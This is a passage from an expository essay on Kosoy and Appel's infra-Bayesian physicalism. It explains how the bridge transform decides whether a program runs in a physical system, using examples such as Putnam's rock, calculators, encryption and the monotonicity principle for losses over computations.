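4. Add up the remaining weight for each pair of a computational universe and a physical state, ignoring α. This is pr, for "projection".
5. Check that the result is one of the contributions in Θ.

The result must be in Θ for every choice of *s*, which means we can change the outputs of programs in any way α allows and stay within the hypothesis. If α contains both 10 and 11, the hypothesis must allow the same physical state with either of them. So if the hypothesis allows that physical state with only one output of Q, α must fix Q's output. We delete the weight outside α because the physical state already excludes those computational universes.

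Kosoy and Appel prove that if we ignore α in Br(Θ), we get Θ back. The transform adds beliefs about which programs run, but it doesn't change what the agent believes about their outputs or about physics.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which uses the transform, describes the framework as still somewhat tentative and says that allowing every function *s* "doesn't feel fully principled". With two programs, there are 256 such functions, and most of them scramble the outputs of both programs together, as if Γ were four unrelated items. The paper adds that the results about quantum mechanics mainly need *s* to be able to turn any computational universe into any other, so they might survive a change in the definition.

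### A calculator, a rock and an unreliable lamp

The simplest case has one program with an output of 0 or 1, so Γ is {0, 1}. Suppose the agent has no idea which output is correct. There are four functions *s*: one changes nothing, one swaps 0 and 1, one turns both into 0, and one turns both into 1.

First, suppose a calculator displays the output. There are two physical states, "screen shows 0" and "screen shows 1", and the hypothesis allows only the pairs in which the screen is right. If α could be {0, 1} when the screen shows 0, θ would give some weight to the triple (0, {0, 1}, screen shows 0). The function that turns everything into 1 would move this weight to (1, {0, 1}, screen shows 0), which we keep because 1 is in α. But the hypothesis doesn't allow an output of 1 while the screen shows 0, so θ would fail the second condition. Therefore α must be {0} when the screen shows 0 and {1}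 when it shows 1, which means the program runs in both cases.

If we replace the calculator with a rock that is in the same state whatever the output is, the hypothesis allows both pairs, (0, rock) and (1, rock). If θ puts all its weight on (0, {0, 1}, rock), every function *s* moves this weight to one of the two allowed pairs, so α can be {0, 1} and the program need not be running. The hypothesis also allows α to be {0}, because the original transform can never rule out that a program runs. A later "conservative" version removes this limitation.

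The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what principled difference there is, if any, between a rock and a calculator. Under the bridge transform, the difference is that the calculator's state, unlike the rock's, depends on the program's output. This answer doesn't refer to what either object is for or how its parts are arranged.

Many devices fall between the two. Suppose a device turns on a lamp with a probability that depends on the program's output:

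| Program's output | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two probabilities | 0.3 | 0.2 |

θ can put a total weight of at most 0.5 on α = {0, 1}, the case in which the program isn't running. If the lamp is on, the function that maps everything to 1 moves this weight to the pair (1, lamp on), where the hypothesis allows at most 0.3. If the lamp is off, the function that maps everything to 0 moves it to (0, lamp off), where the hypothesis allows at most 0.2.

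A contribution can reach this limit. For example, if the output is 0, the contribution can put 0.3 on α = {0, 1} with the lamp on, 0.2 on α = {0, 1} with the lamp off, and the remaining 0.5 on α = {0} with the lamp on.

Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6 gives the general rule for a single program with two possible outputs. Let φ(0) and φ(1) be the probabilities of the physical states for each output. The upper probability that the program is not running, meaning the highest probability that any contribution in Br(Θ) gives to this, is

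1 − *d*(φ(0), φ(1)),

where *d* is the total variation distance. To find this distance, we add up the differences between the two probabilities of each physical state, ignoring their signs, and divide by two. For the lamp, this is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, so the upper probability that the program isn't running is also 0.5. For the calculator, the distance is 1 and the upper probability is 0. For the rock, the distance is 0 and the upper probability is 1.

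Another of their results, Proposition 2.5, helps explain these numbers. Imagine that the device tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the device runs the program and turns on the lamp only if the output is 0. If it lands tails, the device ignores the program and turns on the lamp with probability 0.6. The lamp is then on with probability 0.8 when the output is 0 and 0.3 when it is 1, as in the table. The proposition implies that any mixture of this kind must use the program at least half of the time to produce these probabilities. But a device could produce them while using the program more often, or even while running it every time and scrambling the result before it reached the lamp, so 0.5 is only an upper limit on the probability that the program isn't running.

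### Putnam's rock

Kosoy and Appel don't seem to discuss Putnam's rock, but we can apply their test to it. Suppose a program outputs a seven-letter string and the agent doesn't know whether the string is ABABABA or ABCABCA. These are the runs of the two automata that we matched to the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock passes through s₁ to s₇ in either case, so its states have the same probabilities for both outputs. The total variation distance is therefore 0, and the upper probability that the program isn't running is 1.

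Putnam could find a match in either case because he chose his mapping after the run was known. If we write *yᵢ* for the *i*th letter of the output *y*, his mapping is

*f*ᵧ(sᵢ) = *yᵢ*.

The physical states sᵢ are the same whatever *y* is, so all the information about the output is in the mapping *f*ᵧ, which depends on *y*. The rock supplies only seven distinct states to assign the letters to.

Suppose someone writes the mapping on a card and puts it next to the rock. The card would have been different if the output had been different, so α now contains a single string and the program runs. But α stays the same if we throw the rock away. Whoever wrote the card had to find out the program's output first, just as Copeland needed a real computer to run WordStar before he could label a wall.

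The test also excludes some contrived systems that were harder for Chalmers to exclude. A watch with a dial meets his amended definition for every automaton without inputs, but its readings are the same whatever those automata do. His three regions with growing strings record their initial contents and all their inputs, but not what the automaton does in response. The bridge transform therefore excludes them even in a universe with unlimited storage, where Chalmers's argument from their size would fail.

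All of this assumes that the hypothesis leaves the program's output open. If the hypothesis fixes the output, without any Knightian uncertainty, the program counts as running even if the universe contains only a rock.

An agent can still move the mapping into the hypothesis, but the hypothesis then makes a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. For example, the definition allows an agent to consider a hypothesis on which the rock is warm at noon if program S outputs 1 and cold if it outputs 0. On that hypothesis, the rock runs S. We can test the prediction by running S on a laptop and touching the rock at noon, whereas Putnam's mapping would fit the rock whatever the laptop displayed.

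Kosoy told Filan that the agent starts without assuming any particular connection between programs and physics. It favours simple hypotheses and uses evidence to narrow them down. A law connecting the temperature of one rock to S would complicate a theory of physics and would probably fail when the agent tested it on a few different programs. This reply is weaker if S is too long for anyone to run. The agent could still test similar laws about shorter programs, but for S itself it would have to rely on its preference for simplicity.

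### Other descriptions of the same world

Unlike short mappings, the bridge transform doesn't depend on how physicists describe a rock, as long as the descriptions contain the same information. Switching from a description in terms of atoms to one in terms of waves only renames the members of Φ, and the definition doesn't use their names.

Under the bridge transform, what an object runs depends on how its states would vary with a program's output. Treating every reversible relabelling as harmless would lead back to Putnam's conclusion only if what an object runs depended solely on the series of states it goes through. A reversible relabelling leaves the rock's states the same for both outputs and the calculator's states different. Putnam's mapping isn't a relabelling in this sense, because it can give the same physical state different names depending on whether the output is ABABABA or ABCABCA.

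Descriptions can also differ in how much detail they include. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding detail doesn't change α if the new detail depends on the programs only through what the description already contained. For example, suppose the hypothesis already includes a calculator's screen, and we add the screen's reflection in a window. The reflection depends on the calculator's output only through the screen, so adding it doesn't change which programs run.

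Other details can reveal that more programs run, as with encryption. Suppose a computer encrypts the output of S using a key that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It stores the output itself if the key is 0 and the opposite digit if the key is 1.

| Output of S | Key | Stored digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If Φ records only the stored digit, then 0 and 1 are equally likely whatever S outputs, so the distance is 0 and S need not be running. The same is true if Φ records only the key. If Φ records both, the two digits together determine the output, so the distance is 1 and S runs. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that a more detailed description always gives at least as much information about which programs run.

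For a loss over computations, this means an agent can't stop S from running by destroying the key. If the physical states are complete histories, the key remains part of the history after someone destroys it. It also doesn't matter whether anybody knows the key or could find it. But an agent whose theory of physics leaves out the key may conclude that S isn't running when it is.

### Outputs, not steps

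Chalmers's and Kosoy's tests both rely on counterfactuals. Chalmers changes the physical state and considers what the system would do next, while Kosoy keeps the hypothesis about physics fixed and changes a mathematical fact, the output of the program. Her test doesn't require any particular series of states between the start of a computation and its result.

Suppose a gardener lays out stones in seven rows of nine. There are 63 stones, and if 7 × 9 had been 64, there would have been 64. The arrangement therefore depends on the output of a program that multiplies 7 by 9. On the reading of α used in infra-Bayesian physicalism, such a grid is enough for the computation to run. The stones don't go through the steps of any method of multiplication, and Chalmers would not count them as implementing one.

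The test's breadth is useful for an agent that wants diamonds. The behaviour of a diamond's carbon atoms depends on what the right simulation of carbon atoms would output, so an ordinary diamond counts as running that simulation.

However, the test can't always distinguish different ways of reaching the same result. Suppose P and Q are a slow and a fast program for finding the same binary digit, and the agent knows that they always agree. Its hypothesis then allows only the output pairs 00 and 11. If a laptop runs Q and displays 0, only 00 remains, which also fixes P's output. The laptop therefore counts as running both programs, although it never carries out P's steps.

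This hardly matters for arithmetic, but it could matter for suffering. Suppose program S simulates a person's terrible afternoon and outputs only whether they cry out at the end. If the agent knows that a quick formula gives the same answer, a pocket calculator that evaluates the formula counts as running S. To avoid this, the designers of the loss could make S output a complete moment-by-moment record of the afternoon. A calculator that displays one digit would no longer be enough, because its state wouldn't determine most of the record. The designers would still have to choose how detailed the record should be, much as Chalmers's account requires a choice about which automata count as S.

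They would also need to do something similar for simulations that never stop. Such a simulation has no final output, so the loss would have to refer to programs that calculate its state after a given number of steps.

If S outputs a complete record, a printed copy of the record counts as running S, because the text depends on the output. This sounds absurd but may be harmless, because someone normally has to run S to get the record, and Kosoy's agents don't care how many times a program runs. The same text typed by chance would not count as running S, because it would not depend on S.

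Maudlin's machine Olympia is a more difficult example. Its builder arranged the water troughs to match what Klara would do. The arrangement therefore depends on the record that S outputs, so S runs whether or not metal plates hang between the gears of the spare copies. The loss from S is 10 in both cases, so an agent has no reason to insert the plates. This result doesn't require us to accept that rocks run S, because nobody arranged the rocks to match S's record.

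But on this account S runs even if the arm with the hose never moves, because the builder had to work through the whole run to arrange the troughs. People who think the toothache occurs when the water flows will find this strange. If the troughs had fallen into the same order by accident, the arm could make the same movements without S running. So two machines that do the same things can differ in whether they run S because of their histories. Like Chalmers's conditionals, this conflicts with Maudlin's claim that experience depends only on current activity.

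### A test in quantum mechanics

Calculators and rocks are easy cases because we already know what the answer should be. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the transform to a small model of a quantum universe, where it is less obvious what runs. The model contains an agent with a policy and a memory tape. The agent records its observations on the tape and acts on its surroundings. The programs are the agent's responses to each series of observations it might make, and the agent is completely uncertain about them.

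For each possible policy, the hypothesis applies the Born rule, the standard rule for calculating the probabilities of measurement results in quantum mechanics, to every measurement that one could make on the universe, including the agent. It does not specify how the results of different measurements are correlated. The bridge transform then gives the maximum probability that no version of the agent acts on a given series of observations.

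The answers roughly agree with ordinary quantum mechanics. The upper probability that no version of the agent makes a set of observations is close to 1 if those observations are very unlikely under the standard calculation, and close to 0 if they are very likely. The paper gives counterexamples to exact agreement. It also shows that several versions of the agent can exist at once, with different observations on their tapes, so it describes the result as a kind of many-worlds interpretation.

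This is better evidence for the transform than the calculator example, because the hypothesis covers all possible measurements and doesn't single out the memory tape as the part that computes. But the model is very simple, and its programs belong to an agent whose actions affect its surroundings. The model doesn't test whether the transform gives sensible answers about a program like S, which might run somewhere without affecting anything the agent does or sees.

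## How the agent's own knowledge affects what counts as running

The bridge transform can determine whether a program runs only if the agent's hypothesis leaves the program's output open. Ordinary Bayesian hypotheses don't leave it open in the required sense, because they give every possibility a definite probability. Kosoy has said that for such hypotheses the transform implies, more or less, that all programs are always running. The universe would always count as running 2 + 2, for example. This brings back Putnam's conclusion that a rock runs every program, but here it follows from the agent's beliefs about mathematics.

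### Certainty, odds and ignorance

Suppose a universe contains only a rock, whose state doesn't depend on what a certain program outputs, and under the agent's hypothesis the output is certainly 0. If the program weren't running, α would be {0, 1}. But one of the functions *s* in the definition maps every output to 1, so it would move the weight on (0, {0, 1}, rock) to (1, {0, 1}, rock). The hypothesis gives no weight to an output of 1, so this contribution fails the test. That leaves only α = {0}, so the program counts as running.

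Suppose the program has *n* possible outputs and the hypothesis gives each a probability of 1/*n*, independently of the rock. Let *w* be the weight that a contribution puts on cases in which α contains all *n* outputs, which means the program isn't running. The function that turns every output into the first one moves all of this weight to the first output, whose probability under the hypothesis is only 1/*n*. So *w* can't be more than 1/*n*. A contribution that puts 1/*n* on such a case and nothing elsewhere passes the test, so the upper probability that the program isn't running is exactly 1/*n*. For a program that outputs a number from 000 to 999, this is one in a thousand.

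That contribution adds up to only 1/*n*, and the agent treats the missing weight as if it carried no loss. A contribution that adds up to 1 leaves no chance that the program doesn't run. For each output, the cases whose α contains it have a total weight of at most 1/*n*. Adding these totals for all *n* outputs gives at most 1, and counts each case's weight once for every member of its α. Counting each weight only once already gives 1, so every α has only one member.

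With full Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis allows any output to have all the weight, so the upper probability is 1. In an intermediate case, a hypothesis about a program with two outputs might allow any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 for an output of 0.

| What the hypothesis implies about the output | Upper probability that the program isn't running | The same, if contributions must add up to 1 |
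|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 each have probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| It is 0 or 1, with no probabilities | 1 | 1 |

The 0.4 in the third row is the width of the range from 0.3 to 0.7. When a contribution adds up to 1, the program can count as not running only to the extent that the agent declines to settle on a single probability.

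This is awkward for agents that use rules of thumb. About one in 230 numbers near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime, so it seems reasonable to give a randomly chosen number of that size a 1/230 chance of being prime. If a hypothesis includes this estimate, the upper probability that nothing in the universe tests the number is also 1/230. So the rules of thumb that *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* recommends for avoiding harmful computations work only if they exclude some results and give no odds for the rest, but many useful ones do give odds.

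Definite probabilities about its own actions also distort the agent's choices, because they make it tend to do whatever it thinks it is least likely to do. To evaluate an action, the agent keeps only the contributions that give zero probability to its program outputting anything else. If its hypothesis is certain that it will raise its left hand, the only contribution left for raising the right hand has no weight, so raising the right hand has an expected loss of 0. Kosoy calls this Nirvana, because nothing could be better if losses are never negative. If the hypothesis instead gives raising the right hand a probability of 1%, the remaining contributions add up to at most 1%, which makes raising the right hand seem a hundred times less harmful than it is.

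Kosoy isn't surprised that the theory needs Knightian uncertainty, because an agent that is part of the universe can't contain a full description of something larger than itself. This is a good reason to expect some Knightian uncertainty, but not necessarily about the programs that matter to the loss. Some of those may be simple enough for the agent to have firm beliefs about their output.

### Knowing a result and running the program

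According to Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.7, α can contain a computational universe only if the hypothesis allows that universe together with the physical state. If every computational universe that the hypothesis allows gives 63 for 7 × 9, so does every universe in α. The program that multiplies 7 by 9 therefore counts as running, even if the physical world contains no calculator.

Proposition 2.15 extends this to whatever the agent can derive from manifest facts. Suppose a hypothesis leaves 7 × 9 open but implies that 14 × 9 is twice as much. If a calculator shows 63 for 7 × 9, only computational universes in which 7 × 9 is 63 remain in α, and in all of them 14 × 9 is 126. The programs for 7 × 9 and 14 × 9 therefore both run, although nobody has entered 14 × 9 into the calculator.

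For a perfect mathematician, every program would run in every outcome, even without the calculator. Its hypothesis would allow only one computational universe, *y*, so α would always be {*y*}. Both the happy afternoon H and the suffering S would run whatever the agent did, so a loss over computations would be constant.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves a related result. Suppose a hypothesis implies that one program runs exactly when a second program, which has two possible outputs, outputs 0. Then the second program must run. For example, if someone will run S exactly when a certain large number is prime, then something must test whether the number is prime. This seems right, because the person has to find out whether it is.

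The same work treats the connection between knowing and running as a limit on what a hypothesis can contain. A hypothesis can't include the fact that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something computes 7 × 9. This is sensible if the agent found the answer by calculating, but less sensible if the answer was in the hypothesis all along, as one of the work's own examples shows. In that example, a program can output 1 or 2, and only one physical state is possible. If the hypothesis leaves the output completely open, the conservative version of the transform implies that the program isn't running. If the hypothesis fixes the output as 1, the same version implies that the program is running, even though the physical world hasn't changed.

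How much this matters depends on how the agent gets its knowledge. Kosoy told Filan that the agent chooses a policy in advance for every series of observations it might make, and doesn't revise its hypotheses when it observes something. Suppose a hypothesis leaves the output of S open and implies that a laptop will display that output if someone runs S on it. When the agent reads the display, it follows the part of its policy for that reading, but the hypothesis still leaves the output open. S runs in the histories where the laptop displays S's output and need not run in the others. The agent can therefore learn a lot of mathematics without making its loss constant, as long as the mathematics wasn't in its hypotheses from the start.

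An agent's designers may want to include some mathematics from the start so that the agent doesn't have to rediscover it. Multiplication tables should be harmless, since hardly anyone cares whether 7 × 9 runs. Including the complete record of S would make S count as running in every outcome, but the designers would normally have to run S to get that record, so S would already be part of the universe's history.

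In later notes on how such an agent could learn, Kosoy describes another way to make its beliefs consistent. She separates hypotheses about mathematics from a prior about which facts are manifest in the physical world. If a hypothesis is certain of an output that the physical world leaves open, she adds other possible outputs to the hypothesis until the two agree. In the universe with only a rock, the program then doesn't run, and the hypothesis is no longer certain of the output. This avoids the trivial result by giving up some mathematical knowledge. An agent that had calculated the output itself could keep that knowledge, because its calculation would make the output manifest.

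An agent that wants to prevent S also has a reason not to work out its exact output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* warns that fear of running harmful computations may interfere with learning. One suggested remedy is for the agent to disregard such harm on a single trusted computer. The agent could then learn more easily, but it would ignore the suffering of anyone on that computer.

### Are manifest facts objective?

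Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs run. They conclude that manifest facts may be objective in some sense, but they call for a more formal theory. At first glance these facts seem subjective, because a hypothesis represents an agent's subjective beliefs, and any mathematical fact it contains is manifest. But Kosoy and Appel argue that the agent is also part of the physical universe, so once it has learned a hypothesis, its physical state reflects the facts in that hypothesis, which makes them manifest in the world. Another agent that knew the first to be rational would have to agree that those facts would be manifest if the first agent learned the hypothesis.

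The second answer works for knowledge but not for guesses. If someone multiplies 7 by 9 on paper, the figures they write depend on the product, so even an observer who doesn't know the product can conclude that the program ran. But if an agent merely assumes that S outputs 1, nothing in its memory depends on what S outputs, and S runs under the agent's hypothesis but need not run under the observer's. The second answer also applies only to histories in which the agent exists and has learned the fact, whereas Proposition 2.7 makes the fact manifest in every history that the hypothesis allows, including those in which nobody ever lived.

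Under the bridge transform, an agent can't change what a circuit runs by relabelling its voltages, and its assumptions about mathematics can be wrong. So the first answer doesn't concede Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer, though it may seem to. Two agents who agree on every physical fact about a rock may still disagree about whether S runs if one leaves the output of S open and the other assumes that it is 1. No measurement of the rock would settle the disagreement. They could run S to check the assumption, but after that both would count S as running.

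Kosoy told Filan that she hoped to prove a version of Aumann's agreement theorem for agents in infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP). Robert Aumann showed that two rational people who start with the same prior, and who both know each other's current opinions, can't keep disagreeing. The theorem doesn't apply well to agents that describe the world from their own points of view, because their priors then differ. Kosoy conjectured that IBP agents in the same universe would agree, because they don't privilege their own points of view. She and Appel consider this important for AI, since a user and an AI system that disagree about which facts are manifest can't be minimizing the same loss. Such a theorem would presumably still require the agents to have the same prior, so it wouldn't settle disputes between agents that began with different assumptions about S.

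An agent's verdict on whether a program is running can also depend on how it divides its uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose a screen shows either the output of a program or the opposite digit, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as two hypotheses, the program counts as running under both, because in each case the screen depends on the output. If it combines them into one hypothesis that records only the digit on the screen, the program need not count as running, as with the encrypted digit without its key. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by applying the transform to each hypothesis separately before mixing the results. They show that this is equivalent to including in the physical state a record of which hypothesis is true. This method fixes the verdict for a given list of hypotheses, but it doesn't determine which list to use.

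### If 7 × 9 had been 16

Some of the bridge transform's counterfactuals contain false arithmetic. In an example from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, 7 × 9 is 16 in one member of α and 42 in another. Nothing in the physical world can then depend on which value the product has, so nobody can have entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or calculated it in their head.

But 7 × 9 couldn't have been 16. If we assume it is, then 63 = 16, and subtracting 16 from both sides and dividing by 47 gives 1 = 0. We could then prove that the calculator would show 16 and also that it would show 5.

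IBP avoids this because a computational universe is only a list of outputs and nothing is deduced from it, so the list can give 16 for 7 × 9 and 63 for 9 × 7. To find out what would have happened if 7 × 9 had been 16, we look up which physical states the hypothesis allows alongside lists containing that entry. The counterfactual therefore has a clear meaning, but only relative to a hypothesis.

Two hypotheses can make the same predictions but differ on whether a program is running. For example, the gardener lays out stones in seven rows of nine. One hypothesis takes the number of stones from the output of the multiplication program, so there would have been 16 stones if the output had been 16. Another derives the position of each stone from the gardener's movements alone, so there would have been 63 stones whatever the program's output. Both predict the garden we see, because 7 × 9 is 63.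 But the stones make the program run only under the first hypothesis.

The same could happen with a calculator. Suppose a hypothesis computes the voltage of every transistor with its own arithmetic, without using any outputs from the list. The screen then shows 63 whatever the list gives for 7 × 9, so the calculator no more counts as running the multiplication program than a rock does. If the hypothesis instead takes the result of each small step from the list, and also implies that these steps together determine the product, then by Proposition 2.15 the multiplication program runs.

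Even under the bridge transform, whether a calculator runs a program depends on the observable facts about it and also on whether the hypothesis connects those facts to the program's output in the right way. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism. She notes that one could see it as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless unless combined with beliefs about computable mathematics.

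### Where the connection comes from

An agent that starts without assuming any particular connection between programs and physics can use evidence to refute a hypothesis that wrongly predicts what a calculator's screen will show. But evidence can't distinguish the two hypotheses about the stones, so the agent's verdict about them depends on its prior.

The prior should favour simple hypotheses, but Kosoy and Appel's paper doesn't define such a prior. Kosoy suggested to Filan that one could adapt the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can generate. In her version, the program can also consult an outside source, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about that source's answers.

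In later notes, she sketches a more specific version for beliefs about the physical world. The program that generates a hypothesis can look up outputs in two computational universes, and it must decide whether the second belongs to α if the first is correct. It may exclude the second only if some lookup gave different outputs in the two. If it looks nothing up, α contains every computational universe and no program runs. A hypothesis of this kind can't make a rock run 7 × 9 just by containing the answer.

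However, a program that generates a hypothesis may do its own arithmetic instead of looking up the result. Since multiplication takes only a few lines of code, a preference for short programs may not favour looking up the product over calculating it. If the hypotheses with the most weight did all their own calculations, almost nothing would count as running, and the loss would be close to constant for the opposite reason. A prior that also penalized long running times might help, because one lookup is faster than a million steps of calculation.

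The agent's own program has some protection against this. The agent's choice makes no difference to the physical world under a hypothesis that predicts its behaviour without looking up its program's output. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less ignore a world in which it doesn't exist, and under the transform, this hypothesis describes such a world. So the agent's decisions depend mostly on hypotheses that connect its own program to physics. There is no similar reason for these hypotheses to connect S to physics when S runs on a computer in another city.

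### A rock that plays chess

The prior also has to deal with connections that nobody would take seriously. Suppose a chess program chooses one of White's 20 possible first moves. We divide the temperatures a rock might have at noon into 20 bands and match each band to a different move. If the program advances the king's pawn two squares and the rock is in the seventh band, we match that band to that move. We can then match the other 19 bands to the other 19 moves in about 10¹⁷ ways. Each matching gives a hypothesis on which the rock's temperature depends on the program's output and the rock therefore runs the program.

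All of these hypotheses fit what we observed, and none makes any further prediction, because the program has only one output for the opening position. We chose the hypothesis after we knew the temperature and the move, so in this respect it is like Putnam's mapping.

The choice now counts against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis also covers other chess positions, it predicts the rock's temperature on other days, and with 20 moves to choose from it will usually be wrong. The chance that it passes ten such tests by luck is about one in 10¹³. We could save it by adding a table that matches the right temperature to each move, but every entry makes the hypothesis at least 4 bits longer. Under a prior that halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit, the table lowers the hypothesis's weight by about as much as fitting the observations raises it.

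A hypothesis about a single run of S is never tested this way, so only its length lowers its weight. Suppose it takes 500 extra bits to pick out the rock, specify S and connect the two. The hypothesis then has about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ times the weight of one that leaves them unconnected. An agent in IBP adds up the losses from different hypotheses, multiplied by their weights, so if running S raises the loss by 10, the rock adds less than 10⁻¹⁴⁹ to the total. If the rock runs S whatever the agent does, that amount is also the same for every policy, so it can't affect the agent's decisions.

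This is a better position than Putnam's theorem leaves us in, but it resembles Tomasik's weights on mappings. The rock still runs S under some hypotheses, and the agent relies on its prior to make them unimportant. There are very many rocks and ways to connect them to S, and without a definite prior nobody can calculate the total weight of these hypotheses.

Kosoy calls finding the right prior for general intelligence a big open problem. When a reader asked why the theory needs physical states, since the loss depends only on *y* and α, she replied that they help determine the prior. She added that it may be possible to drop them and define a simplicity prior directly over *y* and α, with the bridge transform as a condition that each hypothesis must satisfy. The prior would then assign probabilities to which programs run without first needing a description of physical objects such as rocks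 or calculators.

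## Why the original bridge transform cannot show that a program is not running

Even if an agent leaves a program's output open, the original bridge transform never lets it be certain that the program isn't running. For a rock whose state doesn't depend on the output, the upper probability that the program isn't running is 1, but so is the upper probability that it is. Kosoy told Filan that the closest an agent can get to certainty that a program isn't running is Knightian uncertainty about whether it is. This is tolerable for an agent that wants programs to run, but not for one that wants to prevent a program from running.

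### Why everything might be running

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent's hypothesis allows either output with the rock. The transform then accepts a contribution with all its weight on (0, {0, 1}, rock), where α = {0, 1} leaves both outputs open and the program isn't running.

A contribution with a smaller α that puts all its weight on (0, {0}, rock) also passes, although here the program is running. The function *s* that changes nothing leaves the weight on an output of 0 with the rock, which the hypothesis allows. The function that turns every output into 1 moves the weight to (1, {0}, rock), and the test deletes it because 1 isn't in {0}.

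The same thing happens with every hypothesis. *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* restates the test as an inequality. For every function *s*, and every function *g* that gives each pair of a computational universe and a physical state a number from 0 to 1, a contribution θ must satisfy

θ(χ[*s*(*y*) ∈ α] · *g*(*s*(*y*), *x*)) ≤ Θ(*g*).

The left side is an expected value under θ, and χ is 1 if *s*(*y*) is in α and 0 otherwise. The right side is the highest expected value of *g* under any contribution in the hypothesis Θ. Shrinking α can turn χ from 1 to 0 but not from 0 to 1, so the left side cannot rise, and the right side doesn't depend on α. So a contribution that passes the test still passes after we shrink α, as long as *y* remains in α.

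Kosoy and Appel state this property, *downward closure*, as Proposition 2.4. If Br(Θ) contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution we can get by moving weight to smaller sets α. The smallest set that contains *y* is {*y*}, which leaves only one computational universe open, so every program runs. Br(Θ) therefore always includes the possibility that everything runs, whether the hypothesis describes a pebble or a data centre. This is weaker than Putnam's claim that the pebble does run everything, because the transform only fails to exclude it.

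### What a closer look might reveal

Kosoy and Appel defend downward closure by arguing that a more detailed description of the world might reveal more computations. Kosoy told Filan that we can describe the universe in terms of tennis balls, people, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields. For all we know, something smaller than quantum fields encodes a lot of suffering humans. An agent can never be sure it has reached the most detailed description.

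Proposition 2.10 makes this idea precise: anything possible under a detailed description must also be possible under a coarser description of the same world. Suppose the coarse description mentions only a rock in a garden. A more detailed one might add a notebook under the rock in which someone has recorded the output of every program. Every program runs under the detailed description, so the coarse description can't exclude the possibility that every program runs. We can add such a notebook to any hypothesis, so the argument applies to all of them. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge a direct tension between this requirement and being able to say that a program isn't running.

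The computer that encrypts the output of program S is a less contrived case. If an agent ruled out S because its description of the computer left out the key, the agent would be wrong.

### A good program and a bad one

Suppose an agent can put either a calculator or a rock in an empty room. The calculator displays the output of program P, which is 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. If the agent thinks P is good, its loss is 0 when P runs and 1 when it doesn't. If it thinks P is bad, these losses are reversed. The agent judges each option by its worst-case expected loss.

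| | Calculator | Rock |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sets α | {0} or {1} | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} |
| Worst-case loss if P is good | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case loss if P is bad | 1 | 1 |

An agent that thinks P is good chooses the calculator, which certainly runs P. With the rock, the worst case for this agent is α = {0, 1}, in which P doesn't run.

An agent that thinks P is bad should choose the rock. But in the worst case, α has only one member and P runs, so the loss is 1, the same as with the calculator. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the rock.

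A device that depends only partly on P's output makes no difference to the second agent either. If *d* is the total variation distance between the physical states for the two outputs, the worst-case loss is 1 − *d* if P is good and 1, regardless of *d*, if P is bad.

Most of us want some programs to run and others not to. Suppose an agent cares about program H, in which someone has a happy afternoon, and program S, in which someone suffers. Its loss starts at 1, rises by 10 if S runs and falls by 1 if H runs. Starting at 1 keeps the loss from becoming negative, which would be a problem because the theory treats missing weight as having zero loss. The agent controls one computer, makes no assumptions about what either program outputs and knows of no connection between them.

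| What the agent does | Loss on the everyday view | Loss if everything runs everything | Worst-case loss under the original transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs H | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Runs S | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Leaves the computer off | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Under the original transform, the agent still has a reason to run H. But the worst case includes S whatever the agent does, so it is indifferent between running S and leaving the computer off. It would also be willing to run H and S together, since the worst-case loss would be 10, the same as for H alone.

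### Replacing a loss with its nearest monotone version

Proposition 3.1 shows exactly which preferences survive. For any loss *L*, define

*L*ₘₐₓ(*y*, α) = the highest value of *L*(*y*, α′) among all sets α′ that contain *y* and lie within α.

According to the proposition, *L* and *L*ₘₐₓ have the same worst-case expected value under every downward-closed set of contributions. Br(Θ) is always downward-closed, so an agent with loss *L* behaves as if its loss were *L*ₘₐₓ.

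The proof Kosoy and Appel published in November 2021 starts with the contribution that gives *L*ₘₐₓ its highest expected value. Moving the weight on each pair (*y*, α) to the subset α′ of α at which *L* is highest gives a new contribution, which is also in the set by downward closure. Its expected value for *L* equals the old contribution's expected value for *L*ₘₐₓ, so the worst case for *L* is at least as bad as the worst case for *L*ₘₐₓ. It can't be worse, because *L* is never higher than *L*ₘₐₓ.

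If P is good, *L*ₘₐₓ equals *L*, because shrinking α can only make P run and so can only lower the loss. If P is bad, *L*ₘₐₓ is 1 everywhere. For the agent that cares about H and S, *L*ₘₐₓ is 10 if H runs and 11 if it doesn't, whether or not S runs.

The collapse therefore affects only wishes that something not run. Unlike under Putnam's theorem, wishes that something run keep their full force. Wishes about what programs output also keep theirs, because shrinking α doesn't change *y*. For example, an agent that wants its own program to answer "help" rather than "refuse" still has a reason to help.

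### The monotonicity principle

The agent acts on *L*ₘₐₓ anyway, so Kosoy and Appel require every loss to have this form. Their *monotonicity principle* is that a loss may never rise because more computations run.

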